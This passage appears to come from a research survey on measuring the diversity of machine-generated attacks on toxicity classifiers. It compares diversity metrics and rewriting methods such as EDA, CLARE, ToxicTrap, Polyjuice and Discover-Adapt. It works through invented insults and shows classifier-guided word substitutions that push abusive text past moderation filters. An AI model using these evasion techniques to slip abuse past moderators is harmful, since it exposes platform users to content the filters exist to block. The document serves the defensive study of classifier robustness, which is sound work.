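To count distinct attacks, researchers often group similar texts and count the groups. Kwon and colleagues call their count "unique attacks". They include only successful prompts and use greedy clustering with a similarity cutoff of 0.7. In its usual form, greedy clustering takes one text at a time and adds it to an existing group if it is similar enough to that group's representative. Otherwise, the text starts a new group.

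With a cutoff of 0.7, the ten texts in A form ten groups, because their similarity of 0.6 is below the cutoff. The ten texts in B form a single group. A developer relying on this count would conclude that A has ten attacks and B has one.

Harm-type measures ignore the text once a judge has labelled it. Coverage is the number of harm types with at least one attack, which is 1 for A and 5 for B. Entropy also takes account of how evenly the attacks are spread. If pₖ is the share of attacks with harm type k,

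H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

and exp(H) is the effective number of harm types. It is 1 for A and 5 for B, whose types are equally common. An uneven set has a lower figure. All five harm types occur in the toxic CivilComments seeds that Lal and colleagues used, but more than three quarters of the labels are "insult", so the effective number is only about 2.2.

If two texts have a similarity of 1 when their harm types match and 0 when they don't, the Vendi score equals exp(H), where H is the Shannon entropy of the harm types. Friedman and Dieng let the user choose the similarity function, so a Vendi score means little unless the researcher reports which function they used.

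| Measure | Level it reflects | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | Wording | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | Wording | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Mean pairwise distance | Wording, tactic and harm type mixed | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Vendi score from embeddings | Wording, tactic and harm type mixed | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Groups at a cutoff of 0.7 | Wording, tactic and harm type mixed | 10 | 1 |
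| Harm types covered | Harm type | 1 | 5 |
| Effective number of harm types | Harm type | 1 | 5 |

No measure in the table separates variety in tactics from other kinds of variety. Researchers can also apply coverage and entropy to tactics, but someone must first label each text by the tactic it uses, such as irony or fiction.

### Text length, sample size and failed attacks

Long texts look less diverse on many measures of wording. A ten-word comment may not repeat any word, while a 200-word comment will use "the" and "you" many times. In Shaib and colleagues' data, news articles averaging 452 words had a compression ratio of 2.62, while journalists' summaries averaging 52 words had a ratio of 2.28. By this measure, the articles are more repetitive, but much of the gap may come from length.

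Shaib and colleagues found that distinct-n and related ratios depended strongly on text length, while Self-BLEU depended on it only weakly. This matters for attacks because some tactics need more words. A generator that hides threats in short stories will tend to have a lower distinct-n than one that writes one-line insults, even if its attacks are more varied.

One remedy is to cut all the texts to the same length, which can change how the generators rank. Before cutting, StableLM's summaries had a higher compression ratio than Llama-2's, at 2.72 against 2.54. After Shaib and colleagues cut every summary to the length of the shortest one for the same article, StableLM's ratio was 2.39 and Llama-2's was 2.96. Cutting also hides any repetition near the end of long texts, and if a new generator produces shorter outputs, researchers have to recalculate the scores of all the others. In *Activation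 Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) cut texts to the median length of each set and warned that this reduced the length bias without removing it.

The number of texts also matters. Kwon and colleagues compared several ways of writing attack prompts, using 1,024 prompts from each. The figures below are averages over three runs.

| Method | Success rate | Unique attacks | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU | Distinct-3 |
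|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning (prompting with examples) | 2.5% | 21 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

In-context learning looks more diverse than Stable-GFlowNet on the last three measures, yet it found less than a sixth as many unique attacks. Kwon and colleagues do not say whether those measures cover all the prompts or only the successful ones, but either way the comparison favours methods that rarely succeed. If the measures cover all the prompts, in-context learning's scores include the variety of about 998 failures. If they cover only successes, its scores come from just 26 texts, which leave less room for repetition than Stable-GFlowNet's 948 or so. The second explanation seems more likely, because the in-context prompts contained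 only about 350 different words.

Failed attacks can greatly inflate embedding measures. Suppose a generator writes the ten insults in set A and ten harmless remarks unrelated to the insults or to each other. The mean pairwise distance rises from 0.40 to 0.86 and the Vendi score from 4.2 to 13, although the generator has found no new attack. A diversity score should therefore include only texts that pass the classifier and are confirmed as toxic by a judge. To compare generators fairly, researchers can draw the same number of confirmed attacks from each. They should repeat the draw several times because one random sample can be more diverse than another, as Shaib and colleagues point out.

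### The embedding model and the clustering cutoff

A similarity of 0.6 can mean different things in different embedding models. One model may respond mainly to topic and another to tone or phrasing. If a model gave the insults in A a similarity of 0.8 and the harm types in B a similarity of 0.4, the ranking would reverse, with Vendi scores of 2.4 for A and 3.9 for B.

Some models also produce scores in a narrow range. Shaib and colleagues tried BERTScore, which compares texts using the embeddings of their words. On one set of news texts, average similarity ranged only from 0.67 to 0.70 across human writers and language models, and it did not separate the two. They advise against relying on BERTScore. Their texts were news articles and summaries, so other embeddings may work better on short abusive comments, but a researcher should check this before using one. A simple check is to embed pairs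 that differ only in wording and pairs that differ only in harm type. If the harm-type pairs are closer together, as in the worked example, the model is a poor choice for finding new kinds of abuse.

The cutoff can change a count of unique attacks just as much. At a cutoff of 0.5, A and B each form one group. At 0.7, A forms ten groups and B forms one, and at 0.9, A forms ten and B forms five. No cutoff puts B ahead, because changing the cutoff doesn't correct the similarity scores.

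The clustering method adds another choice. In a further comparison, Kwon and colleagues grouped the same successful prompts in three ways:

| Method | Successful prompts | Greedy clustering | HDBSCAN | Louvain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 962 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 8 | 78 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 107 | 81 | 88 |

Jailbreak-R1 has about five times as many unique attacks as GFlowNet under greedy clustering, but fewer than half as many under HDBSCAN. Greedy clustering counts every isolated text as its own group, while HDBSCAN finds dense groups and leaves isolated texts out. Greedy clustering suits a developer who wants a list of weaknesses, since a single unusual attack is still a weakness. HDBSCAN shows how many kinds of attack a generator can produce repeatedly. Stable-GFlowNet ranks first under both methods and under Louvain, which finds communities in a network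 of similar texts, so its lead does not depend on which of the three is used.

A count of unique attacks is also hard to interpret without the number of successful attacks. Kwon and colleagues report 33 unique attacks for another method, Rainbow Teaming, but they give its success rate as 66% in one place and as 38 of 1,024 prompts in another. About one success in twenty was unique if the first figure is right, and nearly all were if the second is.

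### The weakness of harm-type labels

B scores higher than A on harm-type measures because whoever wrote the list of harm types chose to separate insults from threats. Merging "obscene" with "sexually explicit" would reduce B's coverage from five types to four. If the list divided insults by what they mock, a set of insults about intelligence, looks and work would cover three types instead of one. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only when they use the same list.

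A fixed list also misses any kind of abuse that nobody has named. A generator that reproduced only the toxic CivilComments seeds that have none of the five labels would have a coverage of zero. Adding an "other" category would show that such attacks exist, but someone would have to read them to find out whether they contain one new kind of abuse or ten.

Human raters also disagree about the boundaries between categories, and models confuse the categories too. Kwon and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to sort attack prompts by harm type, and it put none in its category for sex crimes. When they read the prompts, they found that it had labeled most of the attacks that seemed to belong there "violent crime". Counting the labels may therefore underestimate how many harm types the generators covered.

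Labelling errors can also make coverage too high. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 attacks, all insults, and the judge mislabels 2% of them, spread evenly over the four other harm types. Each of those types gets about five attacks, so coverage is 5 out of 5. The effective number of harm types is more robust, at 1.1, close to the correct value of 1. Requiring a minimum number of attacks per type, or having people check the rare ones, would also expose the error. In practice, the size of the error depends on the judge's accuracy for each harm type.

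In Kwon and colleagues' results, Jailbreak-R1 and Stable-GFlowNet each reached seven harm categories, but violent crime was the most common category for every method. Even with perfect labels, coverage doesn't show this concentration, and neither coverage nor entropy shows whether the attacks within a category differ from one another.

### Composite scores

Because each measure misses something, some researchers combine several into one number. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Constitutional AI*, trained a language model to write toxic replies and scored their diversity as

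diversity = (S_meaning + S_wording + S_judge) / 3

S_meaning is the mean pairwise distance between the embeddings. S_wording is the average of three parts: 1 minus Self-BLEU, the share of distinct words, and the variation in text length. For S_judge, a larger language model rates from 1 to 5 how much the replies differ in their harmful strategies, and the researchers rescale the rating to between 0 and 1.

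Suppose the judge gives set A a 2 and set B a 4, which rescale to 0.25 and 0.75. All the texts are the same length, so the length part of the score is 0.

| | S_meaning | S_wording | S_judge | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Set B | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The two sets have almost equal composite scores, although their strengths are opposite. The judge's score is clearly higher for B, but the other two components outweigh it. Those two components partly overlap, since embeddings also respond to shared wording, so equal weights do not give wording and strategy equal influence. Including length variation also lets a generator raise its score by padding some of its texts.

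Such a score can be hard to interpret, as Fang and colleagues' own results show. They report that a change in training raised diversity from 3.83 to 5.46, but the score is an average of three components between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed 1. Their main text also defines the score differently, as average similarity, so a lower value would mean more diversity. Nor can a reader tell whether the improvement came from wording, meaning or strategy.

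Deshpande and colleagues included quality as well as variety. They generated examples of bad chatbot behaviour, including toxicity, by adding a fixed vector to a language model's internal activations, and then used the examples to train detectors. To choose among settings, they combined success S, coherence C and diversity D in a harmonic mean:

3 / (1/S + 1/C + 1/D)

A harmonic mean penalises a low component more than an ordinary average does. If S and C are 0.9 and D is 0.1, the average is 0.63 and the harmonic mean is 0.25. A generator that succeeds by repeating itself therefore can't get a high score. However, Deshpande and colleagues first rescaled each component so that the worst setting in the comparison got 0 and the best got 1, so adding one very poor setting can change the scores of all the others.

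They also tested whether the composite predicted how well the trained detectors worked, which few papers on diversity measures do. Across the 28 settings for each kind of behaviour, the composite's correlations with detector performance were positive but no higher than 0.49. Success alone correlated negatively with performance, at −0.41 for flattery and −0.57 for answers that contradicted their source. For those unfaithful answers, coherence alone had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.27 for the best composite, a difference that the composite score alone would not reveal. In a follow-up that applied the vector to one layer of the model at a time, the composite did better, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.65 over 24 settings.

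All the diversity scores in that composite measure wording. If A and B had equal success and coherence, the composite would rank A above B, so it offers no reason to look for new harm types.

Measures can also be combined earlier, in the similarity function. Friedman and Dieng show that the Vendi score can use the average of two similarity functions. In the worked example, the embedding similarity can be averaged with a harm-type score, which is 1 if two attacks share a harm type and 0 if they don't. Every pair in A then has a similarity of 0.8, and pairs of different types in B have a similarity of 0.4, which gives Vendi scores of 2.4 for A and 3.9 for B. This ranking may seem more sensible, but it depends on weighting the two functions equally. With 90% of the weight on the embeddings, A again scores higher, at about 3.8 compared with 2.3 for B.

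### Which measures to report together

A useful report includes at least one diversity measure for each level, all calculated on the same confirmed attacks. It should state how many texts the generator wrote, how many succeeded and how many were scored for diversity.

The compression ratio and Self-BLEU work well together for measuring diversity of wording. Shaib and colleagues found that the compression ratio correlates strongly with distinct-n, so adding distinct-n tells the reader little more, whereas Self-BLEU gives largely separate information. They also recommend self-repetition and the part-of-speech compression ratio, which are useful when a generator may be relying on templates. Average text length should be reported alongside all of these scores. For large sets, Self-BLEU may have to be computed on a sample, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts.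 Shaib and colleagues estimated that computing pairwise scores for about 50,000 texts would take between 48 and 800 hours.

The Vendi score is easier to interpret than mean pairwise distance as a measure of diversity in meaning, because it is an effective number of different texts. A report of diversity results should name the embedding model. If it also counts unique attacks, it should give the clustering method and the results at several cutoffs.

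The most informative result for harm type is the number of confirmed attacks in each category, including "other". Readers can use these counts to calculate coverage and the effective number of harm types, and to see which categories contain only a few attacks. The report also needs to list the categories, give the rule for texts with more than one label, and identify the judge. If the generator is meant to vary its tactics, a second table can give the number of confirmed attacks for each tactic.

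A composite score can help researchers choose between training settings, as long as they report its components with it. Where safety allows, they should also share the attacks so that others can recalculate the scores with a newer embedding model or a different list of harm types.

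## Rewriting existing toxic comments, and why the results repeat

The easiest way to write an attack is to change a comment that people have already judged toxic. Some programs swap single words or letters, and others have a language model rewrite the whole comment. Many of these programs come from augmentation, which enlarges a training set by altering its examples while keeping their labels. They can produce thousands of texts from a few original comments, but most repeat the abuse in the original.

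The comment "Only a fool would write this" can illustrate each method. In an earlier example it scored 0.86, above Coral's default threshold of 0.8. Like that example, the rewrites and scores below are invented.

### Random edits and synonyms

Wei and Zou (2019) proposed four simple edits, called EDA ("easy data augmentation"), to help classifiers learn from small training sets. They recommend changing 5% to 10% of the words in a sentence, which is at most one word in a six-word comment.

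| Edit | What it does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Replaces a random word with a synonym | Only a fool would compose this |
| Random insertion | Adds a synonym of a random word at a random place | Only a compose fool would write this |
| Random swap | Exchanges two random words | Only a write would fool this |
| Random deletion | Removes each word with a small probability | Only a would write this |

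EDA edits comments without checking the classifier's output. The first three results still contain "fool", so a classifier that relies on that word will catch them. The last might pass, but few readers would call it abusive. When Lal and colleagues applied one randomly chosen edit to each seed, only 2% of the results in one test got past Perspective.

*Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation* (2023) points out that EDA can return duplicates when a word has no synonym or when one swap undoes another. The paper's version of EDA removes the duplicates.

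A simpler method only replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. But a word can have several meanings, and a program that ignores context can't tell which synonym fits. For example, WordNet has separate entries for "fool" as a silly person, a dupe and a court entertainer. In "Only a fool would write this", replacing "fool" with "sap" keeps the insult, but replacing it with "jester" makes the sentence confusing.

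### Edits guided by the classifier

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, dealt with context by using a masked language model, which learns to fill gaps in sentences. Their program, CLARE, can make three changes at any position:

- Replace hides a word and fills the gap. "Only a ___ would write this" might become "Only a simpleton would write this".
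- Insert adds a gap and fills it, as in "Only a fool would ever write this".
- Merge hides two neighbouring words and fills the gap with one. "Only a fool" might become "Only fools".

CLARE keeps a candidate word z only if the masked language model gives it a probability above a limit k, so that the sentence stays fluent, and the similarity between the new text and the original exceeds a limit ℓ. From the remaining candidates, it chooses the one that most reduces the target classifier's confidence in the correct label. It does this for every position, then applies the most effective changes one after another until the classifier's prediction changes or it reaches its limit on edits.

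In the example, the masked language model might fill the gap with "simpleton", "genius" or "child". "Genius" is fluent and would greatly lower the toxicity score, so only the similarity limit can exclude it.

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, adapted guided editing to toxicity classifiers. Their program, ToxicTrap, starts by finding the words that most affect the target classifier's toxicity score. In the version they recommend, it replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measures how far the score falls.

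| Hidden word | Score without it | Fall from 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| fool | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| this | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| write | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Only | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| would | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| a | 0.86 | 0.00 |

The program edits "fool" first. It can try 20 words with similar embeddings, or change the spelling by adding, removing or swapping letters or by using look-alike characters. Trying the synonyms brings the total to 27 queries (one for the original, six for the hidden words and 20 for the synonyms), far fewer than trying every combination of changes would take. If no replacement for "fool" works, the program keeps the best one and moves on to "this".

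Suppose "moron" scores 0.91, "simpleton" 0.62 and "jester" 0.41. Both "simpleton" and "jester" bring the comment below the threshold, but only "simpleton" clearly keeps it an insult. A search that always keeps the lowest score would choose "jester". The classifier's scores therefore help the program find real attacks but also steer it towards harmless text.

To prevent this, ToxicTrap changes at most 10% of the words, requires each replacement to be the same part of speech, and sets a minimum similarity to the original. The published examples show that these limits don't always work. In a tweet about a band's tour, one version of ToxicTrap replaced a swear word with "lousy", and another, which took its candidates from a masked language model, replaced it with "wild". The second version also replaced slurs in two other tweets with "child" and "wolf". A classifier may well be right to label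 those texts non-toxic.

### Rewriting with a language model

Word edits leave most of a sentence in place, while a language model can rewrite all of it. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) deliberately trained a model to change little. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Each pair was labelled with one of eight control codes that describe how the second sentence differs from the first. The user supplies a sentence and can also specify a code and where the change should go.

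| Control code | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Negation | Only a fool would not write this |
| Quantifier | Only two fools would write this |
| Shuffle (moves phrases) | This, only a fool would write |
| Lexical (changes one word or noun phrase) | Only a fool would read this |
| Resemantic (replaces a short phrase) | Only a fool would put this online |
| Insert | Only a tired fool would write this |
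| Delete | Only a fool would write |
| Restructure (changes the grammar) | Nobody but a fool would write this |

The codes describe grammar and wording, and none specifies a different kind of abuse. Seven of the results still call someone a fool for doing something. The negated version praises the comment's author, so a classifier should let it through.

This is because Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice to generate counterfactuals, small changes that may or may not alter the correct label, so that people could study where a classifier's verdict changes. Only 40% to 63% of the outputs that people labelled kept the original label, depending on the task. The tasks were judging sentiment, comparing questions and deciding whether one statement follows from another, so the figures may not hold for toxicity. In Lal and colleagues' tests, 35% to 49% of Polyjuice's outputs got past Perspective, but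 some of those may have lost their toxicity.

Larger language models can follow an instruction without special training. In a method called Rewrite, Lal and colleagues asked PaLM 2, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to make each seed harder for a toxicity detector to recognise while keeping it toxic. The model can change the tactic as well as the words, for example by replacing a plain insult with an ironic one such as "Only someone of your rare gifts would write this."

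In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single language model writes an answer, criticises it and uses the criticism to revise it, repeating the last two steps until the result meets some condition. The method needs three prompts and no training. Lal and colleagues adapted it by adding a step between the seed and the rewrite, in which PaLM 2 explained why the seed might be toxic. The model then used the explanation to disguise the toxicity.

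For the example, the explanation might be that the comment insults the writer's intelligence, and the revision might be "I see that thinking was optional today." The revision avoids the obvious word because the explanation identified the problem. But the explanation also gives the model a precise description of the harm to preserve, so the revision still insults someone's intelligence. This may be why Self-Refine got past Perspective more often than Rewrite but reached the held-out harm type less often in the one test that included both methods.

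Imitation starts from a collection of human-written attacks instead of a single seed. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained language models to produce texts like those that had already fooled a classifier. Human attackers use many tactics, and a model that learns from them can produce combinations that a synonym program would not. Training with the generated attacks raised accuracy by 11% on unseen attacks in a test of logical inference and by 8% on attacks in a hate-speech test, compared with training on the real attacks alone.

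Imitating human-written attacks can still produce only the kinds of attack those examples suggest. If the people who wrote them never tried threats, a close imitation is unlikely to include any.

### How keeping the meaning keeps the harm type

Augmentation must preserve the label. If a program turns "Only a fool would write this" into "Only a genius would write this" and still labels it toxic, the classifier is trained on a wrong label. Having people check every text would be expensive, so most programs keep the new text close in meaning to the original, on the assumption that the label will still apply.

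The type of harm is part of a comment's meaning, so changing an insult into a threat changes the message. A rewrite that keeps the meaning therefore also keeps the harm type. Requiring rewrites to keep the meaning protects the label, but it also prevents the program from producing new kinds of abuse. Lal and colleagues make a related point about simple word edits, which avoid wrong labels but produce weak attacks.

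This restriction comes from the requirement to stay close in meaning, not from the label. "I know which bus you take home" is as toxic as "You are a fool", so a program could replace one with the other and the label would still be correct. If a judge checked the toxicity of each output directly, the generator could move much further from the seed. But every output would then depend on the judge, whose errors can be large.

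ToxicTrap's similarity limit shows how small the permitted region is. The program measures angular similarity, which in its usual form is 1 minus the angle between two embeddings divided by 180°. A minimum of 0.84 keeps every rewrite within 0.16 × 180° = 28.8° of its seed. Two rewrites of the same seed can then be at most 57.6° apart, so their cosine similarity is at least

cos 57.6° = 0.54

However many rewrites the program generates, this bound still holds, and all of them lie in the same narrow cone around the seed. To cover a wider region, the program needs seeds that are further apart.

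Published measurements fit the argument. Wei and Zou wanted to know whether EDA preserved labels, so they trained a classifier on positive and negative statements from reviews and made nine edited versions of each test sentence. When they plotted the classifier's internal representations, the edited sentences lay close around their originals. They took this as a sign that the labels were mostly still correct. The same plot would worry someone looking for attacks, because the edits had hardly changed what the classifier saw. (Nor does closeness in the classifier's own representation prove that human readers would keep the label.)

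Wu and colleagues had four generators alter 300 sentences, then measured how close the outputs were to the originals and how much the outputs varied. For closeness, they compared the grammatical structure of each output with that of its original, where a larger distance means a bigger change. For variety, they used Self-BLEU, where a higher score means more repetition among the outputs.

| Generator | Structural distance from the original | Self-BLEU |
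|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fills in single words) | 1.32 | 0.47 |
| Polyjuice | 2.13 | 0.34 |
| T5 (fills in phrases) | 3.50 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 6.35 | 0.18 |

The two generators that stayed closest to the original comments also repeated themselves most. Four generators are too few to prove that staying close caused the repetition, and GPT-2 was less varied than T5 even though it strayed further from the originals. These measures describe wording and grammar, so they don't show how often a generator that strays further would produce a new type of harm.

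Li and colleagues came closer to testing the safeguard itself by removing CLARE's limits one at a time. They attacked a classifier that sorts news articles by topic.

| Version of CLARE | Success rate | Similarity to the original | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 79.1% | 0.76 | 86.0 |
| No similarity limit | 82.4% | 0.70 | 86.8 |
| No fluency limit | 95.7% | 0.61 | 162.8 |

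Without either limit, the program moved further from the original and succeeded more often. Removing the similarity limit had a fairly small effect, perhaps because words that fit the surrounding sentence tend to keep its general topic. Removing the fluency limit had a larger effect, but the higher perplexity suggests that many of the additional successful comments were written in poor English.

The limits seem to have preserved the labels. Human judges agreed with the original topic label for 68% of CLARE's altered articles, compared with 71% of the unaltered ones. But a news article's topic is easier to preserve than a comment's toxicity, because a single word may be all that makes a comment abusive. An article about a telephone company is still about business after several word changes.

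### Where the argument is weaker

A program measures meaning only through the similarity of two embeddings, which may change little when the harm changes a lot. In the earlier set of attacks built on one template, an insult and a threat had a similarity of 0.8, so a program that requires at least 0.7 would accept a change from one to the other. Rewriting can therefore produce a new harm type, though this is unlikely.

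Thesaurus errors can also introduce a new harm type. The program replaces words without checking which sense the writer intended, so it can pick a synonym for a vulgar or sexual sense of an ordinary word. This could help explain why Lal and colleagues' judge found the held-out harm type more often in WordNet's outputs than in Polyjuice's for all five types. But the judge was only 76% to 86% accurate, so it could also have mislabelled many ordinary rewrites. Either way, the result doesn't support a simple rule that a stronger rewriter finds more kinds of abuse.

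The argument explains even less about Rewrite and Self-Refine. Neither sets a similarity limit, so PaLM 2 could have rewritten an insult as a threat. Other factors must cause language models to repeat the seed.

### Why language models repeat themselves

One reason the results repeat is that the prompt includes the seed, the comment to be rewritten. An unrelated threat would be a poor rewrite of that comment, even if it met every condition for an attack. When PaLM 2 changed one swear word and left the rest of a comment alone, its output fit the usual meaning of "rewrite". *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou et al., 2025) attributes the same problem to seeds in prompts that draw harmful replies from chatbots, and reports that rewritten prompts stay close in meaning to the originals.

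Examples in the prompt add to the problem. Researchers often show a language model a few successful attacks and ask for more, a method called few-shot prompting or in-context learning. The model continues the pattern, including features the researchers never meant to specify. This may be why the prompts Kwon and colleagues produced this way had such a small vocabulary.

The choice of examples can also leave a harm type out of the prompt. Threats are so rare in CivilComments that a prompt with five toxic comments drawn at random would contain no threat about six times in seven. Balancing the examples would correct this for known harm types, but not for kinds of abuse that nobody has thought of.

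The third cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a language model towards answers that human raters like. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to prefer familiar text even when a less familiar answer is equally good. In their account, the reward for an answer y is

r(y) = q(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here q(y) is the answer's real quality, π₀(y) is its probability before preference training, and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Preference training usually maximises the reward while penalising movement away from the original model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

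π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

When all the answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for each, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

Suppose a model has three equally good ways to rewrite an insult. Before preference training, it mocks the target's intelligence with probability 0.5, the target's job with probability 0.3 and the target's taste with probability 0.2. If α/β is 2, training cubes each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of options, calculated as for harm types, falls from 2.8 to 1.9, even though the raters had no preference among them.

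Zhang and colleagues address this by asking the model for several answers at once, with an estimated probability for each. Asking for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke, while asking for a distribution of jokes tends to produce less likely ones too. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary request, with no further training.

Switching to a different language model may help less than expected. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models respond to about 26,000 real requests that have many reasonable answers. In one test, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. A team that uses several models to get more varied attacks could therefore get the same few ideas from all of them.

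Neither study tested attacks on toxicity classifiers, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Preference training also can't fully explain the repetition. Polyjuice was built on GPT-2, which had no preference training, yet its rewrites stayed close to their seeds because Wu and colleagues had trained it on pairs of similar sentences. Asking for five rewrites with probabilities might turn one insult into five different insults, which would vary the wording or tactic but not the harm type.

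### Repetitive attacks can still succeed

Methods with little variety can still be hard to defend against. Bespalov and colleagues report success rates above 98% against classifiers that assign several harm types at once. An edited text counted as a success only if the classifier gave it no harm-type labels and classified it as harmless. In their opening example, replacing one word of a three-word insult with another insult lowered the toxicity score from 92.83% to 0.066%.

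This is far above the 2% to 20% that word edits achieved against Perspective in Lal and colleagues' experiments. Part of the gap may arise because Bespalov and colleagues attacked classifiers they had trained themselves on Wikipedia comments and tweets, and used only seeds that the classifier had caught. Guidance probably matters too. Lal and colleagues made their edits with TextAttack, a software library that can either use a target's scores to guide edits or apply them as plain augmentation, and they don't specify which they did. The 98% is also a raw rate, so it may include harmless texts like those with "wolf" and "child".

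Access to the model's internals gives a program even better guidance. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, used gradients to find small changes in a text's numerical representation that would increase the classifier's error, then chose real words close to the result. These substitutions changed the verdict on 32.6% to 69.1% of texts for four classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, and on 80.5% for Llama Guard 2. Replacing "observations" with "terms" in "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" changed the verdict to non-toxic, even though the insulting word remained.

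Many of their successes were false alarms rather than missed abuse. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments in their Jigsaw test set were toxic. The program changed the BERT classifier's label on 5,026 comments, so at least 4,443 of those (88%) were harmless comments that the classifier now labeled toxic. The results from ToxiGen, a machine-written set of statements about minority groups, are more relevant because about half of its texts were toxic.

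Even on ToxiGen, thousands of the edited texts that fooled a classifier depended partly on a single component. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off parts of each classifier to find which ones the edits exploited. Disabling one of the 144 attention heads, which pass information between words, restored the correct verdict on about 24% of the texts that had fooled the BERT classifier, and on about the same share for RoBERTa. The edits were also specific to their target, since only 8% to 15% of those made against BERT and RoBERTa on ToxiGen also fooled Llama Guard 2.

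Some repetitive attacks work against many systems. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) changed how harmful messages looked on the page so that people could still read them but software had difficulty recognising them. Readers recognised the harmful content in more than 86% of cases, while each of thirteen moderation systems detected less than 1%. The attack needed only three queries to a detector. It can be dangerous without varying the type of harm, because the message itself can stay the same.

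Sinha and colleagues found that generators with a higher success rate or fewer wrong labels did not necessarily help a classifier resist later human attacks.

### When repetition is what the test needs

To test how a classifier handles spelling, a developer should keep the comment's harm constant. If the classifier catches "Only a fool would write this" but misses the same comment with one extra letter in "fool", the spelling must have caused the miss. If the rewrite had also turned the insult into a threat, the developer couldn't tell which change was responsible.

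The same reasoning applies to dialect, punctuation and the order of phrases. Wu and colleagues made small changes to sentences and checked whether classifiers were right about both the original and the altered version. In the sentiment task, the classifier was right about 93.8% of the original sentences but about both sentences in only 76.1% of pairs, an inconsistency that a test set of unrelated sentences would not have shown.

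Repeating an attack is also useful for checking whether retraining worked. Bespalov and colleagues retrained their classifier on edited texts and tested the altered three-word insult again. It scored 86.84%, close to the 92.83% the original insult had scored before retraining. The retraining had therefore worked for that text, and further edits of the same kind could show whether it worked more generally.

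Such tests need careful counting, because a thousand rewrites of ten seeds are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence. If the classifier misses one rewrite of a comment, it is likely to miss others. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of texts, m is the number per seed and ρ is the correlation between results for the same seed. With 100 rewrites for each of ten seeds and a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 1,000/50.5, or about 20. Ten rewrites for each of 100 seeds would give 1,000/5.5, or about 182. A developer with a fixed number of queries will therefore usually learn more from additional seeds than from additional rewrites, even when the test concerns nothing but spelling.

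## Choosing a harm type first and then writing to it

More seeds add new kinds of abuse only if someone has already collected examples of them. A generator can instead start from the name of a harm type and write a text to fit it. The range of its attacks then depends on the list of names, which may come from the developers or the language model.

### Discover-Adapt

Lal and colleagues built a method of this kind, Discover-Adapt, on PaLM 2. In the discover step, the model names a kind of toxicity. In the adapt step, it receives a seed comment together with that name and rewrites the comment to fit, while trying to make the toxicity harder to detect. The researchers compared three sources of names:

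- In-Seed: the model reads the seed and gives five reasons why someone could call it toxic. The adapt step uses each reason in turn.
- Constitutional 25: the model lists the 25 main kinds of toxicity in forum comments from its general knowledge, without seeing the seed. The adapt step applies all of them to each seed.
- Constitutional 5: the program samples five names from the list of 25 and applies only those.

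To compare the sources, Lal and colleagues kept identity attacks out of their 25 seeds and had PaLM 2 judge whether each output contained one. For each source, they drew ten samples of 50 outputs and reported the mean and standard deviation.

| Source of names | Outputs judged to be identity attacks | Standard deviation | Mean ± one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Seed | 13.4% | 4.9 | 8.5% to 18.3% |
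| Constitutional 25 | 19.8% | 5.0 | 14.8% to 24.8% |
| Constitutional 5 | 26.0% | 4.7 | 21.3% to 30.7% |

The range for Constitutional 25 overlaps each of the others by about 3.5 points. The ranges for In-Seed and Constitutional 5 are three points apart at this width, but they overlap at two standard deviations. The spreads understate the uncertainty because they show only how much samples of 50 differ. Another 25 seeds or another list of names could change all three means.

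In-Seed's low score makes sense, since the reasons a comment is toxic mostly describe abuse it already contains. The better result with five names than with 25 is harder to explain. Lal and colleagues suggest that a diverse set of names is most likely to lead to a new harm type, but the full list is more diverse than any five names from it. If the program drew a new five at random for each seed, the expected share of identity attacks would be the same as with all 25. If it used the same five throughout, the result would depend on which names it drew.

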